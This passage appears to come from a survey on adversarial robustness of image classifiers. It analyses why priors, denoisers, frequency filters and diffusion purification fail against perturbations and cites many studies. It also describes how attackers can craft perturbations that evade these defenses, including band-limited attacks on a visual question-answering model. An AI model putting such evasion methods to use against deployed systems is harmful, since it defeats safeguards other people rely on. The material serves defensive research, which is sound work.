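Let x₁ and x₂ be clean images of different classes that are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint m = ½(x₁ + x₂) lies within ε of both, so an attacker could submit m whichever of them was the original. If both images fit the prior equally well, m is explained equally well as x₁ plus ½(x₂ − x₁) or as x₂ minus the same change. A deterministic method always returns the same image for m, so it is wrong for at least one of the originals. Randomizing the answer can't raise the average success rate above one half, because a method that returns x₁ with probability p is right with probability p when x₁ was the original and at most 1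 − p when x₂ was.

The argument doesn't depend on the algorithm, so it applies to every case with a classifier and to adversarial training. A version of it also applies to solvers without a classifier. If two signals x₁ and x₂ have measurements within 2ε of each other, any output is at least ½‖x₁ − x₂‖ away from one of the signals.

The prior does affect what happens at the midpoint m. Total variation, the nuclear norm and the ℓ1 penalty are convex, so the penalty of m is at most the average of the penalties of x₁ and x₂. The blend with no perturbation then explains the input at least as well as either original, so recovery returns something close to the blend, and the classifier still has to choose between the two classes. With a generator or a diffusion model as the prior, a blend of two animals may be implausible, and recovery may move toward one of them. The resulting image is cleaner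 but no more likely to match the correct original.

The argument does not apply when images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, it would require two images of different classes whose 3,072 values all differ by at most 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. Photographs of different objects must very rarely be that close, so the argument probably does not apply to the standard ℓ∞ tests.

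Under an ℓ0 limit, the halfway image takes half of the differing pixels from each original. Two photographs of different objects differ almost everywhere, so a limit of ten pixels is too small to reach it. With handwritten digits, however, altering only 25 pixels can change how people read them. If the original and altered images both count as clean digits, a limit of 13 is enough to reach the image halfway between them. The early tests of hard thresholding used a higher limit of 55 pixels.

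### Perturbations that fit the image prior

An attacker who knows the prior can also look for a perturbation that satisfies it. One example is a cosine pattern that varies in both directions across a 32 × 32 greyscale image and peaks at 8/255. It changes nearly every pixel but has only one nonzero frequency coefficient, of size 0.5. A method that assumes only a few pixels were altered cannot fit this pattern into its perturbation estimate. If the image already contains that frequency, the method keeps the whole pattern as part of the image.

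Such patterns do fool networks. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, added one fixed Fourier pattern to every image. The pattern changed about 40% of predictions at a size of 10/255 and about 70% at 20/255, across several architectures. The attacker only has to choose the frequency and needs only the network's predicted labels to do so.

They derive the weakness from convolution. With wrap-around edges, a convolution turns a Fourier pattern into the same pattern at a different strength. Without nonlinear operations, a stack of such layers multiplies these strengths together, so the network is most sensitive to the pattern with the largest product. Real networks have nonlinear operations, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

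Every image prior is vulnerable to some perturbation, as in the cosine example: a smooth change for total variation, a few row patterns for low rank, a faint image of another class for the two dictionaries, and another image in the range for a generator. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations through a generative model's latent space instead of pixel by pixel. The decoder makes them smooth, with energy much closer to zero frequency than that of ordinary gradient attacks. Diffusion models have the same weakness in theory. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025), purification shrinks perturbations that point away from the set of plausible images but largely preserves those that run along it.

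However, the argument shows only that a fitting perturbation would pass through recovery, not that one within the size limit can fool the classifier. A strict ℓ0 limit rules out the cosine perturbation. With ten altered pixels out of 1,024, at most 20% of the perturbation's length can fall on any one cosine coefficient. The restricted isometry condition relies on this fact. The protection weakens as the attacker alters more pixels or the defender keeps more coefficients.

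Well-separated classes help less here than they do with the midpoint. They ensure that a small perturbation cannot produce a genuine image of another class, so a correct label exists. But the classifier must still assign that label to every image near the original that the prior accepts.

### How densely perturbations combine learned features

Even attackers who ignore the prior may produce perturbations that violate it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) suggest why in *Feature Purification*. They model an image as a combination of roughly k out of d possible features with random signs, where k is much smaller than d. They prove that training a two-layer network on clean images gives many neurons one main feature plus a faint mixture of almost all the others.

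The mixture has little effect on a clean image because the image contains few features, and their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. When a perturbation contains all d features with matching signs, their contributions add up. The mixture therefore responds about √d times as strongly to the perturbation as to a clean image of the same length, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55.

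Thresholding deletes small coefficients, which removes mostly perturbation because the image has a few large coefficients and the perturbation has many small ones. In the same model, a classifier that ignores small coefficients withstands perturbations of length up to nearly 1/√k, while a linear classifier can fail at about 1/√d. For d = 3,072 and k = 18, the difference is a factor of 13. An attacker can still defeat thresholding, but has to concentrate the perturbation in fewer features and make it larger.

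Adversarial training removes most of the mixture, so the perturbations that still fool the network should be sparser. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-10 with an AlexNet and two ResNets. They first rescaled the perturbations to have a mean and standard deviation similar to those of images, so that size wouldn't affect the comparison. They then rebuilt the perturbations from the first-layer features of adversarially trained networks, using an ℓ1 penalty with many different weights. Perturbations of ordinary networks needed denser combinations than perturbations of robust networks. With the robust AlexNet's features, the example images could be rebuilt using about 4% of the coefficients or fewer.

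Recovery by sparse coding is therefore most likely to work when the classifier is ordinary and the attacker does not know about the recovery step. With a robust classifier, the perturbation looks more like an image and is harder to separate from one. An attack computed through a thresholding step would probably also produce more image-like perturbations, because thresholding removes dense perturbations and leaves only sparser ones, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this.

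### Frequency content

Smoothness priors assume that perturbations have higher frequencies than images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that this holds only in a relative sense. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while adversarial perturbations against an ordinary network have energy spread about evenly across all frequencies. A low-pass filter therefore removes much of the perturbation but not all of it, and the paper warns against expecting JPEG compression to resist worst-case attacks.

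The data set matters too. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect the network's top score. For CIFAR-10 networks, these were high frequencies under ordinary training and lower ones under adversarial training. For ImageNet and its smaller version TinyImageNet, they were low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. A smoothing step tuned on CIFAR-10 may therefore remove much less of the attack on larger photographs.

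*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this with newer networks. An ordinary vision transformer on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did, and more on middle frequencies than the two other ImageNet models it was compared with.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, seem to disagree, since the power of their ImageNet perturbations rises towards high frequencies. The way they add up the power may explain the difference. They sum over all patterns at each frequency, whatever their orientation, and the number of such patterns grows in proportion to the frequency, so even a flat spectrum would give a rising curve.

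The main experiment by Shao and colleagues gives a reason not to treat frequency as the cause of adversarial vulnerability. Networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex were more robust and depended less on the highest frequencies. But pushing ordinary networks directly towards low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, even though the shift in frequency was much larger than in the cortex-matched networks.

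Filtering tests more directly how much a frequency prior can recover. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through low-pass filters of increasing width. As the filters widened, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to around 40% because more of the object passed through, then fell to zero as more of the attack did too. Even when the filter passed only low frequencies, vision transformers were 10–20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

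Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. A peak of 40% is weak support for this, because the attacks did not take the filter into account. Wavelets describe an image by both frequency and position, but *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) tried several types and found none that separated the perturbation completely.

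Attackers can also choose the frequency band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that answers questions about images, projecting the perturbation into a chosen band at every step. With perturbations limited to 8/255, low-frequency attacks changed 95.5% of the answers and high-frequency attacks 94.8%, compared with 95.3% for unrestricted attacks. This model is unusually fragile, since random noise changed about half of its answers. Even so, restricting the band barely changed the attack's success rate, so a frequency prior that fits today's perturbations may not fit those made to evade it.

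### Sparse attacks and patches

If the attacker may change only t pixels, the perturbation is sparse by construction. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong sparse attacks, with 20 altered pixels. Networks adversarially trained with 20-step sparse attacks reached 36.2%, or 61.7% with the TRADES loss. Networks trained with one-step attacks reached only 0% and 31.0% respectively, mainly because one-step attacks alter poorly chosen pixels.

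These attacks satisfy the hard thresholding method's assumption about the perturbation, but 20 altered pixels are far too many for its guarantee to cover a recognisable image. Patches are harder still, because their pixels are next to each other. Unlike a single altered pixel, a uniform 7 × 7 patch near the centre of a 32 × 32 channel puts about four-fifths of its energy into the lowest 81 of the 1,024 frequencies, which also hold most of the image's energy. An attacker can therefore make a sparse patch smooth enough that the method mistakes part of it for the image.

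An ℓ1 limit doesn't guarantee sparsity. Zhong and colleagues point out that AutoAttack's ℓ1 version finds non-sparse perturbations missed by an earlier attack that changes a few coordinates at a time. The usual ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10 is 24, which allows a change of about 2/255 in each of an image's 3,072 values if spread evenly.

### Why a small pixel error is not enough

Even when a prior removes most of the perturbation, the remainder can still fool the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) showed this early on in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained a plain autoencoder and a U-net, which has extra connections that preserve fine detail, to remove perturbations from ImageNet images by minimising the pixel error. The table shows results for attacks of size 16/255 that were computed without taking the denoiser into account.

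| Denoiser | Average pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.036 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.016 | 13.8% |

The U-net removed almost two-thirds of the pixel error but did not improve the classifier's accuracy. The autoencoder's images had more pixel error than the U-net's, yet the classifier was much more accurate on them.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's response to clean and denoised images at each layer, dividing the difference by the size of the clean response. For images denoised by the U-net, this relative difference started small and grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the difference caused by an untreated attack and much larger than that caused by random noise. If every layer enlarged the relative difference by 20%, for example, four layers would undo the effect of a denoiser that halves it.

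Training the U-net to match the classifier's final outputs on the clean image, instead of the image's pixels, raised accuracy to 69.2%, although the resulting images were further from the originals than the attacked images were. The attacks were not designed to account for the denoiser, so this accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, but the mismatch between pixel error and accuracy does not depend on the denoiser being robust.

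Newer measurements suggest that the growth is uneven across layers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) followed attacked images through networks in 12 combinations of data set and model. They calculated the factor by which the squared difference from the clean image grew from each layer to the next, adjusted for the layer's size. In 87.5% of attacked images, at least one factor exceeded the normal range for harmless changes, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. On average, the largest factor made up 70% of the sum of all factors.

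Adding the growth factors somewhat exaggerates how concentrated the growth is, because the factors multiply. In a network with ten transitions, the largest factor makes up 70% of the sum if it is 21 and the other nine are 1, but also if it is 42 and the other nine are 2. In the second case, the nine smaller factors together multiply the difference by 512. Yun and colleagues also studied whole perturbations, not the part that remains after denoising. If that part behaves in the same way, a recovery step inside the network, just before the layer with the largest growth, might work better than one in front of the network.

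Diffusion models show the opposite mismatch: accuracy improves while pixel error grows. Yuezhang and Wei found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images raised their average ℓ2 distance from the clean images from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement came from the model's random noise. When they fixed the noise, purification moved a set of slightly altered images closer together, shrinking the set's radius from 1.00 to 0.24. After purification, the clean and attacked images are close to each other but not to the original clean image.

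The classifier was more robust when purification contracted small changes more strongly. Accuracy under attack was 0.1% with a short purification that left 55% of a small random change, and 35.3% with a long one that left 20%. The attacker knew the fixed noise in these tests, though a defender could keep it secret in practice. At an intermediate setting, knowing the noise lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 23.7%, so much of the protection measured in ordinary tests came from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.
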